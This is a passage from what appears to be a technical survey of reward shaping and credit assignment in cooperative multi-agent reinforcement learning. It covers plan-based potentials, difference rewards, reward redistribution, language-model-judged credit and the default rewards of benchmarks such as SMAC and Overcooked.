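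Their unshaped takers were already good. With two takers against three keepers on a pitch of 20 by 20, they won the ball in 4.8 seconds on average, faster than either of the earlier learners they were built from. To these takers, Devlin and colleagues added knowledge in three versions:

- Separation: a potential over states that rewards all takers equally for spreading out.
- Roles: a potential that also depends on actions and encourages one taker to tackle and the others to mark.
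- A combination of the two.

The results for each version are averages over at least 25 training runs. On a 50 by 50 pitch, shaped takers reached a stable joint policy sooner than unshaped ones, with either two or three takers. With three, the shaped takers also won the ball faster at the end of training, so the shaping had changed which joint policy they learned.

Devlin and colleagues chose these two graphs to illustrate the benefits of shaping. Gao and Toni (2014) report in *Argumentation Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* that the fuller version of the study, *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, has more mixed results. On a 40 by 40 pitch, the same heuristics helped teams of three takers but misled teams of two. Whether "spread out" is good advice seems to depend on the number of players and the space they have.

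Devlin and colleagues argue that the two kinds of knowledge apply well beyond football. Many tasks require agents to keep certain positions relative to teammates or opponents, as when the warehouse robots need to stand at opposite ends of the load. Agents also do better at many tasks if they specialise, with one robot fetching the strap while the other waits. Neither kind of knowledge specifies how an agent should do its part, and the agent can learn to depart from either. For example, a taker with the tackling role can still learn to mark when that works better.

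### Plans turned into potentials

A designer who knows the steps of a task can leave the writing of the potential to a program. Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used STRIPS, a planning language that describes each high-level action by what must be true before it and what becomes true afterwards. "Take flag A", for example, requires the agent to be in room A. A planner chains these actions into a plan, and a program converts the plan into the list of states it passes through. The potential is then

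Φ(s) = ω × (the step of the plan that s corresponds to),

where ω is a scale that makes the last step worth as much as the largest possible task reward.

In the test world, two agents collect six flags spread over seven rooms and halls and then go to a goal. When both have arrived, each receives 100 for every flag the team has collected. An agent can observe only its own position and the flags it holds. One of the plans for agent 1 has nine steps, so ω = 600/9, or about 67. Entering room A raises the potential to 67, taking flag A raises it to 133, and the last step raises it to 600. An agent that leaves the plan keeps the potential of the last planned state it visited, so a detour causes no sudden loss. At the goal the potential returns to 0, as the theorem requires.

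Devlin and Kudenko compared two ways of planning. In joint planning, one planner assigns flags A and B to agent 1 and the other four to agent 2. In individual planning, each agent plans as if it were alone, so both plans include all six flags. The plans clash at flag E, which comes second in both.

Over 30 runs, every shaped team did significantly better than the unshaped one. Teams with joint plans did best and consistently collected all six flags. With individual plans, agent 1 usually walked straight to the goal, giving up its shaping rewards, while agent 2 collected all the flags. The team still earned the full reward of 600 but took longer, so its discounted return was lower. Agent 1's choice makes sense because the reward is shared, so it receives 600 whoever picks up the flags. When it did help, which was rare, it took flag D, and sometimes A, from the end of agent 2's plan and never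 followed the first steps of its own.

### Repairing knowledge that conflicts

Devlin and Kudenko tried several ways to close the gap between individual and joint plans. Competitive rewards made agent 1 participate again, but no team then collected all the flags. Each agent followed its plan for two or three flags and then left for the goal, because the next flag was often gone.

Raising all the starting values in the agents' tables from 0 to 600 made untried actions look attractive, so the agents explored more. Teams with individual plans then usually learned the same division of work as teams with joint plans, though less reliably and more slowly. Their improvement over starting at 0 had a p-value of 0.064, above the study's threshold of 0.05. Reducing the number of flags that appeared in both plans from six to four or two sped up learning and, when the starting values were 0, also improved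 the final result. But removing the overlap requires coordinating the plans, which individual planning was meant to avoid.

A plan can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to teammates. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko note in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* that agents with partly incorrect plans sometimes did worse than agents with no plan. An early method for repairing plans searched the environment to check doubtful parts of the plan. It had to move the agent instantly from state to state, which is possible only in simulation, and it could not handle actions that sometimes fail.

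A later method replaces the plan with a small model of the task, called an abstract MDP, whose states are facts such as "in room D, holding flag D". Solving the model gives each abstract state a value, which serves as its potential. Efthymiadis and Kudenko (2015), in *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, describe how a single agent corrects the model after every episode. If the agent made a given move, the move's estimated probability *p* rises by α(1 − *p*). Otherwise it falls by α*p*. With α = 0.1, a move that the designer gave a probability of 1 drops to about 0.35 after ten episodes without it. In a team, an agent whose partner always reaches flag E first would never experience "take flag E", so the model would gradually stop steering the agent toward that flag.

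In an earlier paper with the same title, *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2014) tried this with two agents that could not share information. The agents performed nearly as well as a team with a joint plan, while in a team with individual plans one agent again gave up and went to the goal. The revision may not explain this result. A plan guides an agent along a single path, whereas the abstract model has a value for every room, and in the single-agent tests false information in the model did no harm even without revision. The two-agent comparison had no team with an unrevised model, so it cannot show whether the improvement came from the revision or from the model.

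In *Context-sensitive reward shaping for sparse interaction multi-agent systems*, De Hauwere, Devlin and colleagues (2016) give agents different potentials for different situations. In their grid worlds, two agents go to the same goal and earn more if agent 1 arrives first. The learning algorithm uses a statistical test to find states where the other agent's position affects the return. In those states, agent 2's potential rewards it for not closing in on agent 1. In all other states, each agent's potential comes from a route plan. The averages below cover the last 100 of 10,000 episodes, across 20 runs in the larger world.

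| | No shaping | Route potential only | Switching potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 30.0 | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| Reward | 217.8 | 255.6 | 276.7 |
| Collisions per episode | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The agents arrived fastest with the route potential alone, but they earned less than with switching. When De Hauwere and colleagues used only the second potential, the agents never learned to reach the goal. Agent 2 instead moved as far from its partner as it could, because this earned a small positive reward. The second potential encoded correct knowledge about the order of arrival, but not about how to reach the goal, which the agents had yet to learn.

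The same team applied the method to a simulated air traffic problem in which three aircraft must pass a point in the right order. Over 50 runs, shaped agents again learned faster. But the coordination potential came from the optimal solution, so this test gives little evidence about a designer who has only partial knowledge.

### Rules that contradict each other

Takeaway, the game in Gao and Toni's study, is KeepAway with learning takers. Their method lets the designer write down conflicting rules and resolves the conflicts at each decision. Each rule is an "argument" that recommends an action to a taker when some condition holds. The designer then ranks the arguments by the aim they serve:

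1. Tackle if you are the taker closest to the ball holder.
2. Mark a keeper if you are the taker closest to it, or the one at the smallest angle to it as seen from the ball.
3. Mark a keeper who is open.
4. Mark a keeper who is far from all takers.

Two arguments conflict if they recommend different actions to the same taker or the same action to different takers. When arguments conflict, the higher-ranked one defeats the lower, and arguments of equal rank defeat each other. The method first accepts every undefeated argument. It then accepts any argument whose defeaters are all defeated by arguments already accepted.

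In one of Gao and Toni's examples, taker 1 is closest to the ball, which is an argument for tackling. It also has arguments for marking either of the two free keepers. Taker 2 has only one argument, for marking keeper 3. Tackling outranks marking, so the method rejects taker 1's marking arguments. One of these was the only objection to taker 2's argument, so the method accepts that argument and recommends that taker 1 tackle and taker 2 mark keeper 3. Gao and Toni proved that the procedure never recommends two actions to one taker or the same action to two takers. It may recommend nothing, in which case the agents learn without guidance on that step.

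The recommendations enter the reward as look-back advice, with a potential of 2 for a recommended action and 0 for any other. Over 30 experiments on a 40 by 40 pitch, the shaped takers won the ball faster than unshaped ones, in teams of two and three. The shaped takers also beat a hand-coded team that followed the recommendations and tackled when there were none. Since both teams had the same recommendations, the learners must have found ways to improve on them.

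No team received the five kinds of advice without the ranking, so it is unclear how much the conflict resolution contributed. The ban on duplicate actions is also domain knowledge, and it does not suit every task. For example, the two warehouse robots have to grip at the same moment, but under these rules at most one of them would receive advice to grip.

### Specifications turned into rewards

Factories have requirements that go beyond finishing the work, such as avoiding collisions. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, translated a list of these requirements into reward terms. In their simulated factory, a 5 by 5 grid of machines, each agent carries an item to several machines and then to the exit. They compared these schemes:

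| Scheme | Rewards and penalties |
|---|---|
| r0 | 5 for each finished item, −0.1 per step |
| r1 | 1 for each finished processing task, −0.1 per step |
| r2 | r1, and −0.2 for using a machine |
| r3 | r1, and −0.1 for trying to leave the marked paths |
| r4 | r1, and −0.4 for a collision |
| r5 | r1 with all these penalties, and −1 for ignoring an emergency signal |
| rx | r1 with the path penalty, then the other penalties added during training |

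Ritz and colleagues trained ten networks for each setting. Four agents learning independently made no progress under r0 because it was too sparse, but all the denser schemes worked. Small penalties were enough to reduce path violations and the use of wrong machines, but reducing collisions took a larger one. Unlike the path penalty, the machine penalty slowed the agents down. With all penalties combined, four agents broke far fewer rules than under r1 and finished just as fast.

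Eight agents also broke fewer rules under r5, but they needed more steps than under r1. Adding the penalties gradually helped the independent learners, which ended up almost as compliant as under r5 and about as fast as under r1. The same schedule disrupted the training of VDN, which sums the agents' values into a team value. In a harder test, six agents had to freeze whenever an emergency signal was active. Agents trained with all the penalties from the start obeyed the signal but failed to finish within 50 steps, while agents trained with the gradual schedule learned to obey it and finish in time. Like De Hauwere and colleagues' potential for arrival order, a penalty can encode a correct rule and still do harm if it is introduced before the agents know the basic task.

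The paper describes the terms as a potential function, but the invariance guarantee does not support these rewards here, so the case for them rests on the measured steps and violations. Most of the experiments used γ = 1 in the shaping and 0.95 in the learner, a mismatch that Ritz and colleagues acknowledge and consider negligible in practice. With γ = 1, the change in a count of finished tasks is a reward for each task, so the terms act as event bonuses. There is also no separate task reward. The emergency test used γ = 1 throughout and set the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, as the theorem requires. Taken literally, this setup gives every policy the same total reward of 0, leaving no preference among policies for the theorem to preserve.

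### Tasks written as automata

A designer may want one team to handle many tasks, including some it was not trained on. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) represents each agent's task as a deterministic finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as events occur. The task "reach token 6, then token 8" has one state for no progress, one for having reached token 6 and one for completion. The agents move on a grid with locked doors, and a door stays open only while an agent stands on a button of the same colour. The team earns 1 when all the agents have completed their tasks and 0 otherwise.

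Agent *i*'s potential is 1 if its own automaton has reached completion and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, an agent that finishes its task receives 0.99 on that step, then loses 0.01 on each later step until the team finishes. The formula does not reset the potential to 0 when time runs out, so if an episode ended after 100 steps and the team had not finished, an agent that had finished its own task would keep a discounted total of about 0.37.

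Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained teams with every combination of three components: the shaping, an up-to-date automaton in each agent's observation, and a pretrained network that encodes the automata. All teams used independent PPO, with five seeds in each of four layouts. Without shaping, every team got stuck in poor solutions in every layout. But shaping alone was not enough in the two-agent layouts, where teams that had to remember their own progress never completed more than half of their tasks, with or without shaping.

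The trained agents held doors open for each other, and an agent with no task stood on a button so that its partner could take a shorter route. The potential of such an agent is constant during the episode, so its incentive to help comes from the team reward. The paper argues that rewarding each agent for its own task would prevent this cooperation. The experiment did not include a team rewarded that way, so it shows that the designer's knowledge helped, but not whether putting it in a potential did.

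### What changes with size

Small domains make it easier to identify what caused a result. In the coordination game, the teams with good and bad potentials differed only in where the designer placed the value 15, so that choice must explain why one team matched every time and the other never did. Because the equilibria are known, we can also tell that the badly shaped agents reached an equilibrium rather than failing to learn. In KeepAway, nobody knows the best joint policy for the takers, so a shorter episode shows only that one team is better than another.

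Results from small domains do not always carry over to larger ones. When Devlin and Kudenko doubled the number of flags to twelve, the high starting values led to so much exploration that they completed only one run. Adding a third agent reduced the conflict between individual plans. This agent started in the middle of the map, so most flags were clearly nearest to one agent, and the agents learned to divide the work sensibly. Teams without reward shaping did significantly worse with three agents than with two.

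Most of these experiments also used hand-chosen descriptions of the state, while larger systems have to learn their own. In Yalcinkaya and colleagues' study, pretraining the network that encodes the tasks seemed unnecessary with two agents. In one layout, shaped teams succeeded in 82% of episodes with pretraining and 86% without it. In the four-agent version of that layout, they succeeded in 74% with pretraining and 57% without it.

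## Experiments on which agent gets the credit

The experiments below change how much each agent receives for a shared result, whereas most of those above changed what the designer knew about the task. Changing each agent's share can help even a designer who knows nothing about routes or roles. Event bonuses also distribute credit, though *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* notes that this has received less attention. An Overcooked experiment described later moves such credit from one cook to the other.

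### The team's score without one agent

The difference reward, introduced earlier as a partial answer to credit assignment, has this formula:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ).

G is the team's score, z is the state (or the state and the joint action), and z₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent *i*'s contribution. The second term, G(z₋ᵢ), is the counterfactual.

Suppose each visitor to a beach chooses a section, and a section with *x* visitors adds x·e^(−x/3) to the team's score. A section adds the most when it has three visitors.

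| Visitors in the section | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the section | 0.72 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Difference reward of each visitor | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

A fifth visitor lowers the section's value from about 1.05 to 0.94, so the visitor's difference reward is about −0.11. A local reward, which gives each agent the value of its own section, would still be 0.94. If the next section is empty, the local reward there is only 0.72, so the visitor joins the crowded section. This is worse for the team, because the two sections are then worth 0.94 together, compared with 1.05 + 0.72 = 1.77 if the visitor takes the empty one.

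The difference reward is higher for the empty section, at 0.72 compared with −0.11. This gap of 0.83 equals the gap in the team's score. The two gaps always match when the other agents' choices stay fixed, because the counterfactual leaves out the agent's own choice and so subtracts the same amount from each option.

The shared reward G has the same gap, but it also depends on what all the other agents do. If two more visitors join a third section that already has three, G falls by 0.16 for everyone, including a visitor who has just made a good choice elsewhere. That visitor's difference reward doesn't change, because the third section's value appears in both terms and cancels. With a hundred agents exploring at once, such changes can hide the effect of any one agent's action.

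*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states formally that, for a single joint decision, replacing the shared reward with difference rewards changes neither the game's pure Nash equilibria nor which switches of action would benefit an agent acting alone.

The result does not carry over to tasks with several steps. Suppose a robot can either deliver a parcel worth 1 or clear an aisle so that its partner can deliver a parcel worth 10 on the next step. Clearing the aisle is much better for the team, but a difference reward computed separately on each step gives the robot 1 for delivering and 0 for clearing, because once the aisle is clear, the partner can deliver without the robot's help. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) reached the same conclusion from theory in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Difference rewards are not potential-based,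 so they must change the equilibria in at least one task.

### Combining difference rewards with potentials

Devlin and colleagues proposed two ways to combine the methods. The table compares them with the simpler rewards.

| Reward | What agent *i* receives on a step |
|---|---|
| Local | the value of its own part of the system |
| Shared | G(s′) |
| Difference | G(s′) − G(s′₋ᵢ) |
| Counterfactual as potential (CaP) | G(s′) + γG(s′₋ᵢ) − G(s₋ᵢ) |
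| Difference reward with potential-based shaping (DRiP) | G(s′) − G(s′₋ᵢ) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |

CaP uses the team's score without agent *i* as that agent's potential, which rewards the agent for moving to states where its teammates do well. The designer must be able to compute this counterfactual score but needs no other domain knowledge. Because CaP is potential-based, it preserves the equilibria of the shared-reward game. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) later based a potential on a similar idea of what would happen if one agent were absent.

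DRiP adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward. This preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, which may differ from those of the original game.

The first test used a beach with five sections, each with a capacity of 7 instead of 3, and 100 independent Q-learners. The agents started in two sections and could stay or move one section left or right. In the best outcome, seven agents occupy each of four sections and the other 72 crowd into the fifth, for a score of about 10.3. Devlin and colleagues trained each team for 20,000 episodes and repeated this 30 times.

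When each episode lasted one step, scores were lowest with local rewards, higher with the shared reward and higher still with difference rewards. DRiP reached the highest score and converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. A team counted as converged once its score had stayed within 5% of its average over the last 150 episodes for ten episodes in a row.

Much of that speed probably came from the potential, which assigned agents to sections in the same proportions as the best outcome. Devlin and colleagues also tried weaker advice, such as sending every agent to the middle or spreading the agents evenly. A potential that rewarded agents for being in slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final score under both the shared reward and the difference reward. Teams with difference rewards and this bad advice still did as well as teams with the shared reward and its best advice.

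CaP outperformed the plain shared reward, but with one-step episodes it did worse than the shared reward combined with the hand-written potential. With five-step episodes, the hand-written potential helped much less, and CaP did better.

In the second test, four agents started near the centre of a grid and had to observe four points of interest near the corners. One point, chosen at random for each run, was worth 5 and the others 1. Only the best observation of each point counted. The potential rose with distance from the centre, so it encouraged the agents to spread out without indicating where to go.

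On a 10 by 10 grid, local rewards worked as well as difference rewards, since the agents had little reason to get in each other's way. On a 100 by 100 grid, where actions failed 5% of the time, local rewards did better than difference rewards. DRiP scored highest on both grids, and on the larger one its score was 196% higher than that of difference rewards alone. That comparison makes DRiP look somewhat stronger than it is, because difference rewards alone were a weak method on the larger grid. An agent far from every point has a difference reward of 0 wherever it moves, so it needed the potential to guide it.

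Using CaP as the potential in DRiP usually gave worse results than difference rewards alone. Devlin and colleagues explain that the two terms carry the same knowledge, so combining them only adds noise.

### Credit for several objectives

Many teams have more than one objective. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome improves one objective without making another worse. In *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2018) computed a separate difference reward for each objective, rescaled the results and added them with fixed weights.

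Mannion and colleagues extended the beach problem with two types of visitor and a second objective, an even mix of types in each section. The objectives conflict, partly because a section with an odd capacity cannot be both exactly full and evenly mixed. They worked out the Pareto optimal scores by checking every possible distribution of visitors, so they could measure how close each team came to the optimum. The table shows how many of these scores each method found over 50 runs.

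| Reward | 50 agents, capacity 3 (12 optimal scores) | 100 agents, capacity 5 (19 optimal scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 12 | 16 |
| Shared, with a potential for the middle section | 10 | 0 |
| Shared, with a potential for spreading out | 1 | 0 |
| Shared | 0 | 0 |
| Local | 0 | 0 |

With 100 agents, the potential for the middle section brought the team much closer to the optimal scores than the shared reward alone did. Early in training, agents using this potential also learned faster than those using the difference reward.

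Mannion and colleagues then simulated a power station with ten generators. Nine agents each set the output of one generator every hour for a day, and the tenth generator made up any shortfall. The agents had to keep down fuel costs and emissions while staying within the tenth generator's limits. For each agent's counterfactual, they assumed that the agent had left its generator's output unchanged since the previous hour.

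| Reward | Cost ($ million) | Emissions (100,000 lb) |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 4.11 | 28.83 |
| Shared, with a potential for low output | 2.92 | 4.53 |
| Shared | 2.76 | 3.91 |
| Shared, with a potential for high output | 2.72 | 3.68 |
| Difference | 2.66 | 3.33 |

Local rewards did badly because each agent cut its own fuel use without regard to the whole station. The low-output potential had a similar problem. When a random generator failed halfway through training, the agents with difference rewards adapted fastest. An earlier evolutionary algorithm had found cheaper and cleaner schedules (2.52 and 3.10), so the experiment supports difference rewards over other rewards for learning agents but doesn't show that using them is better than other methods of scheduling generators.

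Mannion and colleagues also prove that difference rewards preserve the ranking of an agent's actions on every objective. The proof compares immediate rewards in a single state, with the other agents' actions fixed, and assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. It therefore does not cover the robot that clears an aisle, whose contribution appears a step later. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also kept credit for each objective separate, but used a learned critic to estimate it.

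### Finding the missing score

The main practical obstacle is calculating the counterfactual, a score for something that never happened. Mannion and colleagues note that the designer needs the full state, every agent's action and the exact formula for the team's score. The designer must also choose a default action to stand in for the missing agent and have a central system that sends each agent its own reward. A potential function requires none of these, but someone has to write it.

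If the formula is unknown, a network can learn to estimate the score. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, measured what this costs. They compared three sources for the counterfactual:

- the true reward function
- a network trained to predict the reward on each step
- COMA, a well-known method whose critic predicts the return for every action an agent could take, and which credits the agent with the prediction for its chosen action minus the average over its options

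In a task where rovers spread out over landmarks, all three methods learned good policies with three agents, but only the true reward function still gave high returns with eight. In a predator-prey game, the reward network came close to the true function even with eight agents, while COMA did poorly. Castellini and colleagues suggest that predicting a reward is an ordinary regression problem, whereas COMA's critic learns partly from its own changing estimates and must be accurate even for actions the agents rarely take.

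These methods differ in more than where their credit comes from, whereas Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, kept the learning algorithm (MAPPO) fixed and changed only the reward. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a simulated fire on a 64 by 64 grid. The simulator can return to any moment and replay one step without one agent's firefighting. That agent's difference reward is the extra burning that results.

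Both versions of the step must use the same random numbers for the spread of the fire. When Moghaddasi gave them different random numbers, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger and almost half of the credits were negative, even though firefighting can never increase burning in this simulator.

Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each reward and tested them on thirty new fires. The burn score, which measures how long the cells of the map burned (lower is better), was 26.6% with the shared reward, 24.7% with a local reward for treating cells on or beside the fire, and 20.9% with difference rewards. Under the local reward, two agents that treat the same cell each get full credit, and agents also get credit for work that prevents no burning. Difference rewards beat both alternatives for all eight seeds, and they still beat the shared reward when Moghaddasi changed the rules on water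 and firebreaks.

A fourth group used credit from a COMA-style critic and scored 27.0%, no better than the shared reward. Half of these agents had stopped learning because their action scores had gone outside the permitted range. Removing that limit did not help.

Moghaddasi then compared four of the trained critics with replays to the end of the episode. The critics' predictions explained more than 90% of the variance in the team's return, but the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the twenty possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. The size of the credit may matter little in training because the algorithm rescales it. The ranking matters more, but Moghaddasi could not check its accuracy because the results were too noisy even with 256 replays per action.

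Moghaddasi's teams trained on a difference reward that covered only a single step. An agent therefore gets no credit when its firebreak stops the fire ten steps later, the same gap as in the blocked aisle example. Moghaddasi proposes replaying several steps to close this gap.

Another problem is that difference rewards can be as sparse as the original reward when agents must act together. A warehouse robot that waits alone at the load has a difference reward of 0, because there is no lift with or without it. When both robots lift, each has a difference reward of 1, since neither could have lifted alone. Moghaddasi describes a 2016 method, D++, that adds imaginary copies of an agent and measures how the score changes. With one copy at the other end of the load, the waiting robot would earn credit before its partner arrived.

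Teams of language models avoid part of the obstacle because a program can restore an earlier state from the text written so far. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one model from such a team, scores the team's answer again, and rewards that model based on the difference between the two scores.

### Splitting a late reward over agents and steps

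When the team's score arrives only at the end of an episode, an agent also needs to know which of its steps mattered. Reward redistribution trains a network to divide the final return R among all agents and steps. In TAR², a method from Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agent *i* receives

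rᵢ,ₜ = wᵢ,ₜ · wₜ · R

on step *t*. The weights wₜ add up to 1 over the episode, and the weights wᵢ,ₜ add up to 1 over the agents on each step. If the lift is worth 1, step 30 has a weight of 0.2 and the left robot's weight on that step is 0.7, the robot receives 0.14. The designer writes no intermediate rewards. The network learns the division by predicting the final return from everything the agents observed and did.

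Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² on one map of SMAClite, a simplified version of a StarCraft combat benchmark, where five soldiers fight six. The simulator normally gives points for damage, kills and victory during the battle, but here the agents received the total only at the end. TAR² did better than splitting the total evenly over all steps, and better than AREL, an earlier method that divides the reward over time but not between agents. It did worse than the simulator's normal rewards. The delayed total still included the designers' points for damage and kills, so the test shows how well TAR² recovers when those points were earned and by which agent, not whether it can replace them.

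Kapoor and colleagues also present a proof that TAR² is potential-based shaping and preserves optimal policies. The proof sets γ to 1 and defines the potential as the part of the final return that agent *i* has received so far. This potential equals the agent's whole share of the return at the end of the episode, but the theorem requires it to be zero then.

Suppose one joint policy earns the team 1 and gives the left robot 20% of the redistributed reward, while another earns 0.9 and gives it 60%. Each robot also receives the team reward, so the left robot's total is 1.2 under the first policy and 1.44 under the second, even though the second is worse for the team. The robots' combined totals are 3 and 2.7, which rank the policies correctly. The redistribution therefore preserves the best policy for a single controller that maximizes the combined reward, but it can change which policy earns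 each agent the most when they learn separately.

In *TAR²*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) extended the tests to three SMAClite maps and three tasks in a football simulator, again withholding rewards until the end. They changed the network so that it also takes the final outcome into account and predicts each agent's actions. TAR² earned more reward than the other redistribution methods in all six tasks, and in football it matched or beat the best hand-designed dense rewards. Removing either addition, or the rule that the redistributed rewards must sum to the final return, made learning slower or less stable. The results are reported as average reward per agent, so they don't show how many more battles the teams won.

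### Ranking robots by their camera images

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MARS-RA*, take the credit from a multimodal model, a language model that can also interpret images. During training, the model sees what two robots' cameras show, reads a description of the task and judges which robot is contributing more to the team. It compares every pair in both orders, because the order of the images can influence its answer. A program then turns the comparisons into a reward:

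1. It fits a score cᵢ to each robot so that the probability of robot *i* beating robot *j* is e^cᵢ / (e^cᵢ + e^cⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into ratings.
2. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.
3. It uses each robot's share as its potential, with a potential of zero at the end of the episode.

Suppose two robots start with equal shares and the left robot moves ahead by one point. The formula gives the left robot a 73% chance of winning a comparison and a share of 0.73. With γ = 0.99, its shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.73 − 0.5, or about 0.22, while its partner receives about −0.23.

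The shaping reward rises for one robot only when it falls for another. Summed over the team, it is γ − 1 = −0.01 on every step until the episode ends, whatever the robots do, so QMIX and other algorithms that train on the team's total reward would learn nothing from it. Wang and colleagues used MAPPO instead.

The three simulated tasks gave a reward of 1 for success and −1 for a collision or running out of time. Robots could also drop out when their batteries ran low and return later, which makes it harder to use methods that assume a fixed team. The table shows the success rates after 50 million training steps, averaged over five seeds.

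| Task | MAPPO alone | With MARS-RA |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots pass through a doorway | 2% | 52% |
| Three robots herd sheep into another room | 6% | 68% |
| Four robots collect balls | 3% | 46% |

Wang and colleagues also asked the model to score each robot directly from 0 to 1 and used these scores in a potential. This helped less, and the results fluctuated more. Comparisons may be easier for the model than scores, but they require more judgments, and MARS-RA improved with more comparisons. No team trained on the tasks' own dense rewards, so the experiment does not show how the model's judgments compare with rewards written by someone who knows the task.

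Wang and colleagues used those dense rewards to check the judgments. Judgments from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the main experiments, matched the rewards 70% of the time, while those from the smallest model they tried matched 43% of the time. More accurate models produced better teams. Most errors came when both robots were facing a wall.

In Overcooked, MARS-RA performed about as well as the strongest competing method, and direct scores worked equally well. Wang and colleagues trained two robots in a simulated copy of a real room and then tested them on the doorway task in the room itself. The robots succeeded in 16 of 25 attempts. They did so without the multimodal model, which MARS-RA needs only during training.

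## The test environments and the rewards built into them

Most comparisons of learning algorithms for teams of agents use the same few simulated environments. Each has a default reward, which often includes native shaping, meaning intermediate rewards that the environment gives unless a researcher turns them off. The agents can therefore train on a good deal of domain knowledge even when the researchers add none of their own.

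### What the teams do

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a team of units from the strategy game StarCraft II fights units that the game controls. Each agent commands one unit, sees only its surroundings, and can move, attack a chosen enemy or wait. Map names give the two sides, so 5m_vs_6m means five marines against six. SMACv2 keeps the rules but draws new unit types and starting positions for every episode. SMAX recreates these battles in JAX, a library for fast parallel computing, so it runs without StarCraft II.

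In Overcooked, two cooks put ingredients in a pot (usually three onions), wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. The kitchen's layout determines how much they depend on each other. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter splits the kitchen, with the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving point on the other, so one cook has to pass everything across.

Two environments involve collecting things on a grid. In Level-Based Foraging, agents and food items have levels. Agents collect an item by standing next to it and loading it on the same step, but only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. In the robotic warehouse, robots bring requested shelves to a workstation and must put each one back before taking another. Papoudakis and colleagues' tests showed a wide difference between MAPPO and QMIX in this environment.

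Google Research Football offers full matches and short "academy" drills, such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. In Simple Spread, one of the multi-agent particle environments (MPE), agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. VMAS is a simulator with many small robot tasks, including pushing a heavy package to a goal (Transport) and carrying a ball on a plank (Balance). In POGEMA, each agent must find its way to its own goal on a grid with obstacles while seeing only nearby cells.

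The table lists the rewards. The values for Overcooked and SMAX come from *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), and the football values come from *FoX* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2024).

| Environment | Task reward | Native shaping | Who receives the shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, SMACv2 | 200 for a win, before scaling | damage to enemies; 10 per kill; optional penalties for the team's own losses | whole team |
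| SMAX | 1 for a win | reductions in enemy health | whole team |
| Overcooked | 20 to the team per delivered dish | 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a dish when one is needed, 5 for picking up cooked soup | the cook who acts |
| Level-Based Foraging | a share of each item's value to every agent that helped load it | none | – |
| Robotic warehouse | 1 to the robot that delivers a requested shelf | none by default | – |
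| Google Research Football | 1 for a goal, −1 for conceding one | optional 0.1 for each checkpoint on the way to the goal | the player with the ball |
| Simple Spread | none separate from the shaping | on each step, minus the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent; −1 for a collision | whole team for distance, the agents involved for collisions |
| VMAS | depends on the task | usually progress towards a goal | depends on the task |
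| POGEMA | 1 to each agent that reaches its goal | none | – |

### Domain knowledge in the default rewards

SMAC's default reward is based on the assumption that hurting enemies leads to victory. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a reward proportional to damage, plus 10 for each enemy defeated and 200 for winning, all scaled so that the highest possible return is 20. On the map 3m, three marines fight three others, each with 45 hit points. If each hit point of damage counts as 1, a perfect battle earns 135 + 30 + 200 = 365 before scaling. A team that kills two marines and leaves the third with 5 hit points, but loses the battle, earns 130 + 20 = 150. That is 8.2 out of 20 after scaling, so a team can average a return of 8 without ever winning.

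The bonus for kills encourages the team to focus its fire. If the team spreads 90 points of damage evenly over the three enemies, it earns 90 and all three can still shoot back. If it concentrates the same damage on two of them, it earns 110.

Overcooked's shaping rewards follow the steps of the recipe. For one soup, the cooks earn 3 for each of the three onions they put in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish and 5 for picking up the soup. The total of 17 is almost as much as the 20 for delivering the soup. In the Forced Coordination layout, the cook beside the pots earns 14 of the 17, and the cook beside the onions earns 3 for picking up the dish. The team can't make soup there without passing onions over the counter, but neither cook is rewarded for it, so the team has to discover the layout's main act of cooperation on its own. Agents can also exploit the reward for picking up soup, as a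 later section describes.

Two Overcooked studies that both use "the default reward" can train their teams with different amounts of shaping. The reference configuration in JaxMARL, the library that Urgun used, gradually reduces the shaping during training. Urgun kept it constant to match the schedule of the rewards under test.

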